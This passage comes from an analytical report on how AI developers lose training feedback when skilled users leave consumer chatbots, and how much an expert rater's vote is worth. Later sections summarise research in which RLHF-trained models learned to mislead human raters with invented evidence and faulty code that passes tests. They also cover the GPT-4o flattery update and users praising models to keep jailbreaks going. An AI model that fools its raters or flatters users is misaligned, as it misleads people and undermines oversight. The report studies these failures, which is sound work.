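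| GitHub: Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Life of the account for chats on GitHub's website, under a 2026 change | Apparently stays out of training |
| Google: Gemini personal accounts, free or paid | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or up to three years for chats that people review | Lets Google use the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
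| Google: Gemini work accounts | Not without permission | Up to 36 months in the Gemini app, as the customer decides | Helps fix bugs and improve safety, but not train the models |

The five-year figure for Copilot comes from a New Stack article on GitHub's new policy. In August, GitHub (2026) also announced that it would keep Copilot chats on its website for the life of the account instead of 28 days, starting no earlier than 28 September. Keeping chats longer doesn't give GitHub permission to train on them, so this change doesn't bring business customers' chats into the training data.

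People who have opted out of training can still send feedback, but they may have to give up some privacy. With OpenAI, a thumbs-down can make the entire conversation available for training. With Google, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. A doctor who has just pasted in a patient's notes has good reason not to send feedback. People who work with confidential material may therefore give less feedback, even though they are often best able to judge the answers.

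### A new contract can work like exit

Under these rules, the type of contract matters more than the user's skill or the price of the plan. An experienced consultant who pays for ChatGPT Pro contributes to training by default, while a trainee whose employer has bought ChatGPT Business doesn't, even if both use the same model.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as they stood in 2025, cover software developers who build products on Gemini. Once a developer activates a billing account, Google treats all their use as paid, including use that remains free of charge, and doesn't use their prompts or the model's answers to improve its products. This can happen even if the developer keeps using the same model in the same way.

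When customers keep their data out of training, the effect on training is much the same as if they had left, even if they are happy with the product. Sometimes an employer makes this decision. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows people to use Copilot on the university's code only through licences that the university manages, or through a personal plan if they turn off training and get written approval first. In both cases, GitHub loses this work as training data.

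A programmer who also has a personal Copilot account at home takes only their professional work out of GitHub's training data. But that work could be the more informative part if people take on harder problems or check answers more carefully at work.

A business contract can remove most of a team's conversations from training. Suppose a team has 1,000 conversations with Claude each month and rates 1 per cent of them. If the team members have individual plans and allow training, Anthropic can use all 1,000 conversations. If they have a Team plan, it can use only the ten they rated, or none if the employer has turned ratings off. The ten may be more useful than ten chosen at random, because someone has judged them, but Anthropic can't train on the team's behaviour in the other 990.

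It is mostly true that people's feedback is lost when they leave if that feedback is ordinary conversations, but less true of ratings. It is even less true of feedback used for oversight, since Google uses business customers' ratings to fix bugs without training on them. Some businesses also agree to share data for training, for example through Anthropic's Development Partner Program.

The rules also let individuals withdraw their data from training without changing plans. This form of exit is easy to overlook because the person keeps using the public product and the developer keeps the subscription. If lawyers, doctors and other people with confidential work opt out more often than others, developers could lose training data from skilled users even if none of them leave. We can't tell from the rules how often people opt out or who does.

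A developer may keep learning from people's old conversations after they move to a business plan, so the effect of their leaving may take time to appear. OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations, and GitHub commits in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* to stop collecting data from the moment a user opts out. Anthropic can keep chats for five years if a user has allowed training, although it won't use a chat in future training once the user deletes it.

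### What GitHub learned from Microsoft employees

In the year before its 2026 policy change, GitHub began training Copilot's models on interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. GitHub says this brought "meaningful improvements", including programmers accepting a larger share of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

GitHub published no figures with this statement and didn't describe what it compared. The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, because programmers sometimes accept buggy code. A model could raise its acceptance rate by writing code that looks more familiar, without making fewer mistakes.

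Even if the code improved, the result doesn't show that the employees' skill was the reason. GitHub may have benefited just from having more data, or from seeing how people use Copilot in real projects. A better test would train one copy of a model on data from experienced programmers and another on the same amount of data from beginners, and compare how well the models' code works.

If data from people who use Copilot at work is especially valuable, GitHub loses something by not training on its business customers' data. But GitHub got data of this kind from Microsoft's own staff, which casts doubt on the worry that public models can't replace the feedback they lose. GitHub evidently doesn't consider the Microsoft data enough, since it is adding data from its own employees and from individual users to cover a wider range of uses.

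Developers may find it harder to get expert feedback from their own staff in fields other than software. A software company employs plenty of programmers who use its coding assistant every day, but it probably employs far fewer nurses or tax lawyers. If those professionals move to business plans, the developer can't replace their feedback just by collecting more data from its employees.

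## Are skilled users leaving the default products?

Usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI show skilled work moving to coding tools and business accounts, but it is much less clear that skilled people are giving up the public products. The data mostly count conversations, so the figures can shift when new users arrive or existing users start using a second product.

### Where skilled users can go

Apart from models that are closed to the public, skilled users who leave the default products have three main alternatives: a business plan, a developer interface or an open-weight model. With each successive option, the original developer sees less of how they use the model.

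An accountant whose employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise still uses an OpenAI product. OpenAI doesn't train on these conversations by default, but it can study them. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort more than 8 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages by type of work, without any researcher reading them, and compared them across job titles. OpenAI can therefore learn that finance staff ask about tax, but software that recognises tax questions won't necessarily detect wrong answers to them.

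A developer interface, or API, lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Suppose a law firm builds a contract checker on Anthropic's API. Anthropic receives the requests and returns the answers, but when an answer is bad, the lawyers complain to whoever runs the contract checker. Anthropic hears about it only if that person passes the complaint on.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without its developer seeing how they use it. If a programmer swaps ChatGPT for a model on her own computer, neither OpenAI nor the new model's developer sees her work. But many people who choose these models don't run them on their own computers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 and found that most of those who used Llama, Meta's open-weight model, did so through another company's interface. That company may well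 collect feedback that Meta never gets.

### What changed on Claude.ai

The most detailed evidence on where skilled work happens is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from both its consumer website, Claude.ai, and its API, all from one week in February. It used software to match them to a standard list of occupational tasks.

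After August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14 per cent on the API and fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai, in relative terms. These tasks still made up 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, more than any other type of task. Anthropic describes the change as coding work moving from the website to the API.

Other measures suggest that Claude.ai conversations became more casual.

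| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Share taken up by the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Schooling needed to understand the user's prompt | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |

The rise in personal use probably doesn't mean that professionals are leaving. Anthropic sorts conversations into personal use, coursework and work. If personal use and coursework together made up 54 per cent of conversations in both months, work's share stayed at about 46 per cent. The growth in personal use was matched by a fall in coursework, which Anthropic attributes partly to students being on winter break.

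Work on Claude.ai may have become slightly less specialised. Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the average hourly wage of Americans who do it, and its estimate for Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Coding had moved to the API, and people were more often asking simple questions about things like sports results and the weather.

The drop in schooling is small, and schooling here is a measure of the prompt, not of the user's expertise. A cardiologist who asks whether two drugs are safe together may write a question that a twelve-year-old could read, but still be one of the few users who would spot a dangerous answer.

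### Newcomers change the averages

The web-traffic company Similarweb estimates that Claude.ai had 16.8 million visitors in August 2025 and 111 million a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Even if all the earlier visitors had stayed, they would have made up only about 15 per cent of the later total, so the audience would look different whether or not anyone left.

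User growth alone could explain why the average schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic found that the schooling needed rises by almost a year for each additional year since the user signed up. If newcomers' prompts need one year less than everyone else's, newcomers would have to account for only 30 per cent of conversations to cause this drop, with no existing user leaving or changing their habits. Anthropic says that a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

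Although coding's share of Claude.ai conversations fell, the number of coding conversations may well have risen. Similarweb estimates that monthly visits grew 37 per cent, from 148 million in August 2025 to 203 million in January 2026. If conversations grew at the same rate, an 18 per cent smaller share would still mean about 12 per cent more computing and mathematical conversations (1.37 × 0.82 ≈ 1.12), though visits are only a rough guide to conversations.

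When many beginners join a product, the effect on the training signal can resemble that of experts leaving, because experts supply a smaller share of the judgments in both cases. But if the experts have stayed, a developer that can identify their judgments can give them more weight. Experts who stay also continue to contribute to oversight. A pharmacist who reports wrong doses, for example, still does so, although her reports may be harder to find among the others.

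### The same person in a different product

Some of the growth in the API's share of computing tasks could come from the way Anthropic counts them. A large share of Anthropic's API traffic now comes from Claude Code, its programming tool, which breaks a piece of work into many small requests. Anthropic labels each request as a separate task, so a bug fix that would be one conversation in Claude.ai might produce twenty entries in the API data.

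Programmers on individual Pro or Max plans use Claude Code under the same consumer terms as the website. In the Economic Index, their coding has moved to the business side, but Anthropic can still train on it with their permission. The published API data don't show how much Claude Code use falls under individual plans, so the 14 per cent rise is a poor estimate of lost feedback.

Individuals who use Claude heavily may not need a business contract either. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro, Max and Ultra plans between the free version and the Team plan.

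Moving to Claude Code may still change what Anthropic learns. The latest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, compares Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks. When people wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt from the user. Each change a writer asks for gives Anthropic a hint about what was wrong with the draft, so a writer who gives one instruction and edits the result elsewhere provides almost none of this feedback, even on the same plan as someone who asks for a dozen changes.

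The feedback may also be about a different model. Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable model classes, was used in 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations. A skilled programmer's complaint about Opus may help Anthropic improve its other models, which probably share some of its faults, but it is less direct evidence about the answers most people get in chat.

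The June edition doesn't suggest that Claude.ai kept getting more casual. Personal use made up around 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. A simple average over the week is about 39 per cent, slightly below February's 42. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because June's includes Cowork, which probably lowers it.

People also use assistants from several companies at once. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers, 82 per cent had used at least two in the previous six months and 53 per cent had used at least three. Someone who tries Claude and keeps ChatGPT has only partly left OpenAI, and may judge ChatGPT's answers better after seeing another model answer the same question.

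Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, so their respondents were unusually keen users, and more than a quarter were software developers. The survey is therefore fairly useful for studying the people who might be leaving, though it represents the public poorly. Of the 149 ChatGPT users who gave their plan, 51 per cent had a free account, 39 per cent paid for an individual one, and only 9 per cent were on a team or enterprise plan. So in late 2025, most of these users were still giving OpenAI their feedback under consumer terms.

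Technical users also didn't seem to be losing patience with quality, though Hirschman's argument suggests they would. They rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for other users. These averages leave out people who had already given up on ChatGPT, so the survey can't rule out that the most demanding users had left. Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which may mean some were looking for a replacement.

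### Business accounts at OpenAI

Business use of ChatGPT was small until recently but has grown fast, according to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million consumer conversations, about 30 per cent of which were work-related. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. By late 2025 it had 800 million weekly users and 7 million paid workplace accounts, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Lifts the Lid on Enterprise AI Boom With New Report*.

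By a rough comparison, most work-related ChatGPT use was probably still on individual plans. For 7 million workplace accounts to produce as many work messages as 700 million consumers, the average workplace user would have had to send about 30 times as many messages as the average consumer.

That may no longer be true. ChatGPT Enterprise seats had grown ninefold in a year, according to *Enterprise AI adoption accelerates as organisations deepen workflow integration*, a news summary of OpenAI's figures from late 2025. OpenAI's later reports on business use give growth rates instead of a new number of seats. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025.

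Much of the growth therefore came from existing customers using ChatGPT more. This continued through 2026. Between April and November, requests per active business user rose 1.4 times, and requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5 times, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Staff in technical fields such as engineering used these models more than staff in administration and sales. So professional work can shift towards business accounts even if no more people get them.

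It is harder to tell whether this work came from personal accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* describes business adoption as following widespread personal use. If so, many people with business accounts probably used to ask the same kinds of question in personal ones, which supports the worry that skilled users are leaving the default products. But some of the work must be new, because employees who can connect ChatGPT to company files can ask for things they couldn't before.

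The worry is also justified only if skilled people leave the default products at a higher rate than others. Business accounts go to a wide range of staff. Six months after the average firm adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 per cent of its weekly users, and managers and directors about 24 per cent. Early-career workers and trainees were only 7 per cent, but they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm and 13 more than executives, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). Much of the work that moves to business accounts therefore comes from people still learning their jobs.

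This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that the users who leave for business plans are mainly experts, because a trainee accountant, for example, knows more about accounting than most free users. Chatterji and colleagues also lacked job titles for some users and didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they couldn't tell whether technical staff were more likely than others to use ChatGPT.

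American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise had a median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for those without it. That suggests the default products are most likely to lose feedback from experts at large companies. A tax adviser who works alone has no employer to buy a business plan and may stay on a personal one for years.

Business use is also spreading to fields where AI developers find expert feedback harder to replace. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* tracks Codex, the company's tool for delegating programming and other long tasks. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of business users who worked with Codex each week grew 5-fold in engineering, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal departments. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so 108-fold growth could mean a rise from 10 lawyers to 1,080. Many of these lawyers may have been trying this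 kind of tool for the first time. Still, legal work is harder to check automatically than code, so losing lawyers' feedback would matter out of proportion to their number.

OpenAI's consumer dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans up to September 2026 but leaves out Codex, and OpenAI warns that the dataset "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". A programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex on the same Plus plan would disappear from the data as if she had left.

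### Companies that adopt Chinese open-weight models

American companies are also turning to open-weight models from China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

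These are companies choosing a component for their products, which is different from a skilled person abandoning a chatbot. If a delivery company switches its customer-service software from OpenAI's API to a Chinese model, OpenAI loses revenue and can no longer see that traffic. But OpenAI wasn't training on the traffic by default, and the delivery company's engineers may still have their own ChatGPT accounts.

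Cursor fits the worry more closely. Its users are programmers, and some of them might otherwise be correcting code in ChatGPT or Claude. When they reject a suggestion, Cursor's maker is best placed to learn from it. But they chose Cursor as a coding tool, and might have done so whichever model it ran on.

There is less evidence that individuals are moving to open-weight models. About a quarter of respondents in the survey by Awan and colleagues had used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and 12 per cent had used Llama. But most had used several assistants, so trying DeepSeek doesn't mean they left ChatGPT. Llama also had the lowest average satisfaction rating, 2.95 out of 5, although only 21 people rated it. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so open-weight models may appeal more to skilled users now.

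### The skilled users who are still there

Long-standing users of Claude.ai still differed from newer ones in February 2026, which suggests that not all the experts had left. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to be using Claude for work, and they went back and forth with it more often instead of handing over the whole task. Their typical requests included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users were more likely to ask for a haiku or ideas for party food.

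Experienced users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for model, country and type of use. Easier requests therefore don't fully explain the gap.

However, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it might have counted a conversation as a success when the user accepted a wrong answer and thanked Claude for it. The result therefore shows that long-standing users get more of what they ask for, but not necessarily that they are better at catching mistakes.

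The comparison also leaves out people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude, whom Anthropic says it can't observe. If half the experts had left, the rest would still look more skilled than the newcomers. The result is good evidence that some skilled users remain, but it is little help in estimating how many have left.

Similarweb estimates that 45 per cent of new Claude.ai users now come back after six months, up from 25 per cent. The 2025 OpenAI study found that groups of consumers who joined ChatGPT at the same time became more active over time. This would be surprising if the heaviest users were leaving in large numbers, although the study ended before most of the growth in business accounts.

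Scientists are a more direct test, because most of them can judge answers in their own field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. All of them came from consumer plans, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis made up about a third of the sessions in Claude and almost half of those in Claude Code. The study came out in November 2026, more than a year after the starting point Anthropic uses to measure coding's shift to the API, so plenty of expert work was still happening under consumer terms. Without a similar count from 2025, we can't tell whether there was more of it before.

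OpenAI has given academics a separate plan. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on this plan. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more scientific expertise. A developer would lose this kind of feedback if scientists left, but OpenAI could still study it even though these scientists were no longer on an ordinary plan.

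Ordinary consumers also still use ChatGPT for skilled work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) presents data from nearly 100 countries on 165 kinds of work that people do on individual plans, including programming and analysing business data.

Outside researchers can't easily find out how many skilled users have left, because a few AI companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that the public datasets lean towards casual use, so they miss many skilled users. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data and collected the data for them.

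A study of this kind could follow the same people over time. Anthropic has already linked about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of their sessions on Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code over a few weeks. Doing the same over a year could show how many experienced users stop using Claude.ai after they take up Claude Code, and how many keep using both. People who left for another company would appear only as inactive accounts, so Anthropic would have to ask them why they stopped.

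## How much more does a skilled user's feedback tell a developer?

Losing skilled users hurts training only if their judgments are more informative to a developer than other people's. On a question with a right answer, one accurate vote can be worth many inaccurate ones. The difference matters most when few people notice that an answer is wrong, because extra votes from everyone else then make the result worse.

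### What one vote is worth

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns people's choices into scores for a reward model, treats all raters as equally reliable. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead give each rater a quality score q. With probability q, the rater makes an informed choice, which follows the usual formula. Otherwise, the rater picks one of the two options at random.

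P(rater prefers A to B) = q × 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) + (1 − q) × 1/2

Here the gap is A's score minus B's. When one answer is clearly better, informed choices are right and coin tosses are right half the time. If q is the share of choices that are informed, label accuracy p equals q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2p − 1. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore making an informed choice 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a rater who is right 60 per cent of the time.

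Suppose the developer wants to measure the small gap between two nearly equal answers. That gap shifts the first rater's votes four times as far from an even split as the second rater's. Random error in a vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so the developer needs 4² = 16 times as many votes from the second rater to measure the gap equally precisely.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. For a single vote, it is the squared slope of the voting probability divided by the variance of the vote. For nearly equal answers the slope is (2p − 1)/4 and the variance is 1/4, which gives:

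information per vote = (2p − 1)² / 4

| Label accuracy | (2p − 1)² | Number of raters at 60% with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 16 |

The skilled rater's advantage is even larger when one answer is clearly right and the developer only needs to identify it. Matching one rater who is right 90 per cent of the time takes a majority vote of about 40 raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

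The same expression appears in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011), a study of how to get reliable answers from low-paid online workers. The number of workers needed for each task is inversely proportional to the crowd's average value of (2p − 1)², so two crowds with the same average accuracy can need different numbers of workers. If everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 0.16. If half are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half are guessing, accuracy is still 70 per cent but the average is 0.32, so the second crowd needs half as many workers per task. However, the developer has to identify the good raters to get that benefit.

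Methods that skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on comparisons also lose signal when labels are wrong. According to a formula in *ROPO* (2024), if 90 per cent of informed people prefer one answer but random errors flip a fifth of the labels, the model learns a preference of only 74 per cent.

### Differences that are easy to miss

A rater's accuracy also varies from question to question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, two answers about a child's medicine might look equally careful, although one gives ten times the safe dose. If laypeople split evenly between them, the reward model is trained to score them about equally. A nurse's vote is most useful in cases like this, but may be no more useful than anyone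 else's for comparing two birthday poems.

In Xing's model, the information in a vote also varies with roughly the square of attention when attention is low, so halving attention cuts the information to about a quarter. More votes can make up for this if attention is equally low everywhere, but uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most people vote correctly on every pair.

In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. With the numbers filled in, about 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C, because C's fault is obvious next to B. The majority picks the better answer in each pair, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, and B's large majority over C raises its score above A's.

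This is an exception to the rule that uninformed raters only weaken the training signal unless they share a mistake, but it may not matter much in practice. Xing searched 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, for the inconsistencies that uneven attention would cause. These inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the results, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance. They were largest for coding questions. Pooling votes from different people on different questions could also have caused them.

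### When most raters share a mistake

The formula for information per vote works only if raters are right more than half the time. Suppose a product has a million users, 200,000 of them skilled, and one of its answers contains a persuasive error. Suppose also that skilled users choose the correct alternative 90 per cent of the time, but the error fools most of the others, who choose correctly only 45 per cent of the time.

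| Skilled users who remain | Share of all users | Accuracy of all votes together | Chance that most of 1,000 votes are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | One fifth | 54% | 99% |
| 100,000 | One ninth | 50% | About 50% |
| 42,000 | One twentieth | 47.25% | 4% |

Once half of the skilled users have left, the votes contain no information about which answer is correct. If more leave, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer slightly higher, and training makes the assistant more likely to give that answer.

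Collecting more votes reduces random noise but can't correct a shared mistake. More votes make the developer more certain of the right answer if accuracy is 54 per cent, but more certain of the wrong one if it is 47.25 per cent. At the lower accuracy, the majority of 10,000 votes would almost never be right. Karger and colleagues have to assume that workers are right on average, because if they aren't, "there is no way we can correct for this".

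The example depends on the other users being right only 45 per cent of the time. If they were right 51 per cent of the time, the majority would still be right even if every skilled user left, although the developer would need far more votes to detect this. The departure of skilled users reverses the training signal only for errors that fool most of the remaining users.

The developer could also avoid the problem by identifying the skilled users who remain. Even 42,000 of them are plenty if the developer counts their votes separately. The method Aczel and colleagues propose gives less weight to raters whose choices look random, based partly on how well their votes fit the scores estimated from everyone's votes. This works against careless raters, but if most people make the same error, the experts' votes won't fit those scores.

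Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way to test users' attentiveness without relying on the majority. The developer shows users pairs of answers from two models, one known to be better overall. Attentive users should choose the better model's answer more than half the time, and people who click at random should choose it half the time. If attentive users choose it 70 per cent of the time, someone who chooses it 60 per cent of the time is about half as attentive.

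This test measures general care rather than knowledge of a particular field. A tax lawyer and a careful layperson might get the same score, though only the lawyer would spot a false claim about tax. The simplest version also assumes that the better model is better by the same margin on everyone's questions. If the weaker model were better at tax law, the lawyer's correct votes would make her look careless.

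### Do experts really judge differently?

The gap between 90 and 60 per cent is an assumption, and the best direct comparison of experts with ordinary raters found a smaller gap. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

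*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these comparisons. In about another 14 per cent, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Even if the experts were right every time the groups picked opposite winners, they would be only about 9 percentage points more accurate. The gap may be larger on the other comparisons, since these were probably easier than most: both raters in each group agreed. But the two experts gave different verdicts on half of all the comparisons in the dataset. This suggests that either a graduate degree doesn't make someone right 90 per cent of the time, or many of these comparisons had no right answer. MultiPref doesn't include correct answers, so we can't tell which from its data.

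Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. A developer that only wants to know which of a few models people like best may therefore lose little if the experts leave. But the match was partly luck, because at least one model changed places 28 per cent of the time when Jha resampled the data. With ten models, the estimated chance of a change was 86 per cent. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so disagreements that cancel out in a ranking could still affect it, although Jha didn't test this.

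Experts may also be the only people who can still improve a good reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of the field, reports that in many cases reward models already judge answers better than non-expert raters, and that only the highest-quality human judgments improve them further. If so, comparing skilled users with ordinary ones understates what a developer loses when the skilled users leave, because ordinary users' votes may no longer improve the reward model.

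Raters can also become more accurate with help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same raters judged three similar sets of answers. For the first set, they saw only the conversations. For the second, they also had guidelines and a description of each task, and for the third, they could also use search engines and other AI models. Each addition produced a better reward model. By giving the remaining raters better tools, a developer can therefore replace some of the expertise it loses, at least where someone can look up the answer.

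### Answers that fool skilled people

Training can produce the kind of persuasive error that turns votes against the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. The rewards for answering questions came from reward models based on people's verdicts. The reward for writing programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

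Wen and colleagues then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after this training. The raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. They approved more of the answers from after training, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task | Raters' accuracy before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 57.1% | 41.5% |
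| Questions, with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% |

In the first case, the raters were right less than half the time, so the assumption of 45 per cent in the earlier example is realistic for some tasks. On programs they were still right more than half the time, but by the information formula, each verdict carried only about a nineteenth as much information as before.

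The raters worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first test. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less.

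These raters weren't beginners. The programmers were students with experience in Python, and many of those judging the questions were teachers, writers or editors. Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with more or less skilled people, so the experiment doesn't show how much better real experts would have done, or how they would have done without a time limit. It also covers only one round of training on models that are now very old.

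Another result from the same experiment better supports the case for skilled feedback. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. A more accurate signal fixed much of the problem, and skilled users are one possible source of such a signal.

Wrong advice from a model can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions on their own and then with a model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when physicians who had first answered correctly then received wrong advice, they kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and only 35 per cent of the time if it had one.

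A doctor who knows the right answer can therefore still give a thumbs-up to a wrong one if it comes with a convincing source. For such errors, even an expert's accuracy may fall below half, in which case keeping experts on the public product wouldn't protect the training signal. But the study measured whether physicians changed their answers, not how they would have rated the model. A physician working without time pressure might also open the source and find the mistake.

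### How noisy is ordinary users' feedback?

People in experiments are paid to concentrate, while chatbot users mostly want to get something done. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what users write after seeing an answer, using two public collections of conversations. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a request to fix something or the same question in different words.

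Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In the collection from Chatbot Arena, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to keep producing harmful material. A developer that simply rewarded answers followed by "great job" would train the model to break its rules.

Using the content of complaints to produce better training examples improved a model's performance on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complicated requests from real users.

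Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They took 1,000 answers that real users had complained about and asked two models to improve them, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 70 per cent of the time without the complaint and 89 per cent with it. The smaller model fixed it 26 per cent of the time without the complaint and 53 per cent with it.

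So even the better model missed almost a third of the faults until it saw what the user had written. The exact figures are uncertain, because an AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's. But the pattern was the same when the researchers planted the errors, and the judge was much more reliable in that test. The larger model fixed 95.6 per cent of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without it, while the smaller one fixed 77.9 per cent with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it.

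Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier studies underestimated feedback because they relied on AI judges to compare the results. When the larger model could fix a real user's problem only with the help of the complaint, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 34 per cent of the time. The judge tended to miss the faults that the model could not find on its own, which are also the faults that a developer most needs a person to recognise.

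These experiments concern written feedback, which the information formula doesn't cover because it only compares votes. A skilled user's vote is worth at most a few dozen ordinary ones under that formula, but no number of thumbs-down ratings can give a developer the information in a written correction. The researchers didn't sort users by skill, so the experiments don't show how much of the useful feedback came from experts.

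### The update that users liked

Users' ratings and experts' impressions conflicted over the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. In a trial before the launch, OpenAI measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they used the model. The results were good, as were those of its automated tests. The only contrary evidence came from a few expert testers who felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI launched the update.

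A larger trial probably wouldn't have led to a better decision. If people tend to like flattery when they first see it, asking ten times as many of them only measures that preference more precisely. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On that account, the company asked the users in the trial too early, and they weren't necessarily bad judges.

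None of the experts explicitly reported flattery during the hands-on testing either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The tests used to approve a launch didn't measure flattery, so the experts' impressions weren't backed by a score that OpenAI could weigh against the trial's results. It has since promised to block launches because of such impressions, even when the trial data look good.

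The testers were experienced designers on OpenAI's staff, so the company had their judgment without relying on any customer. The episode suggests that a developer can have skilled feedback and still go with the majority.

### Facts and preferences

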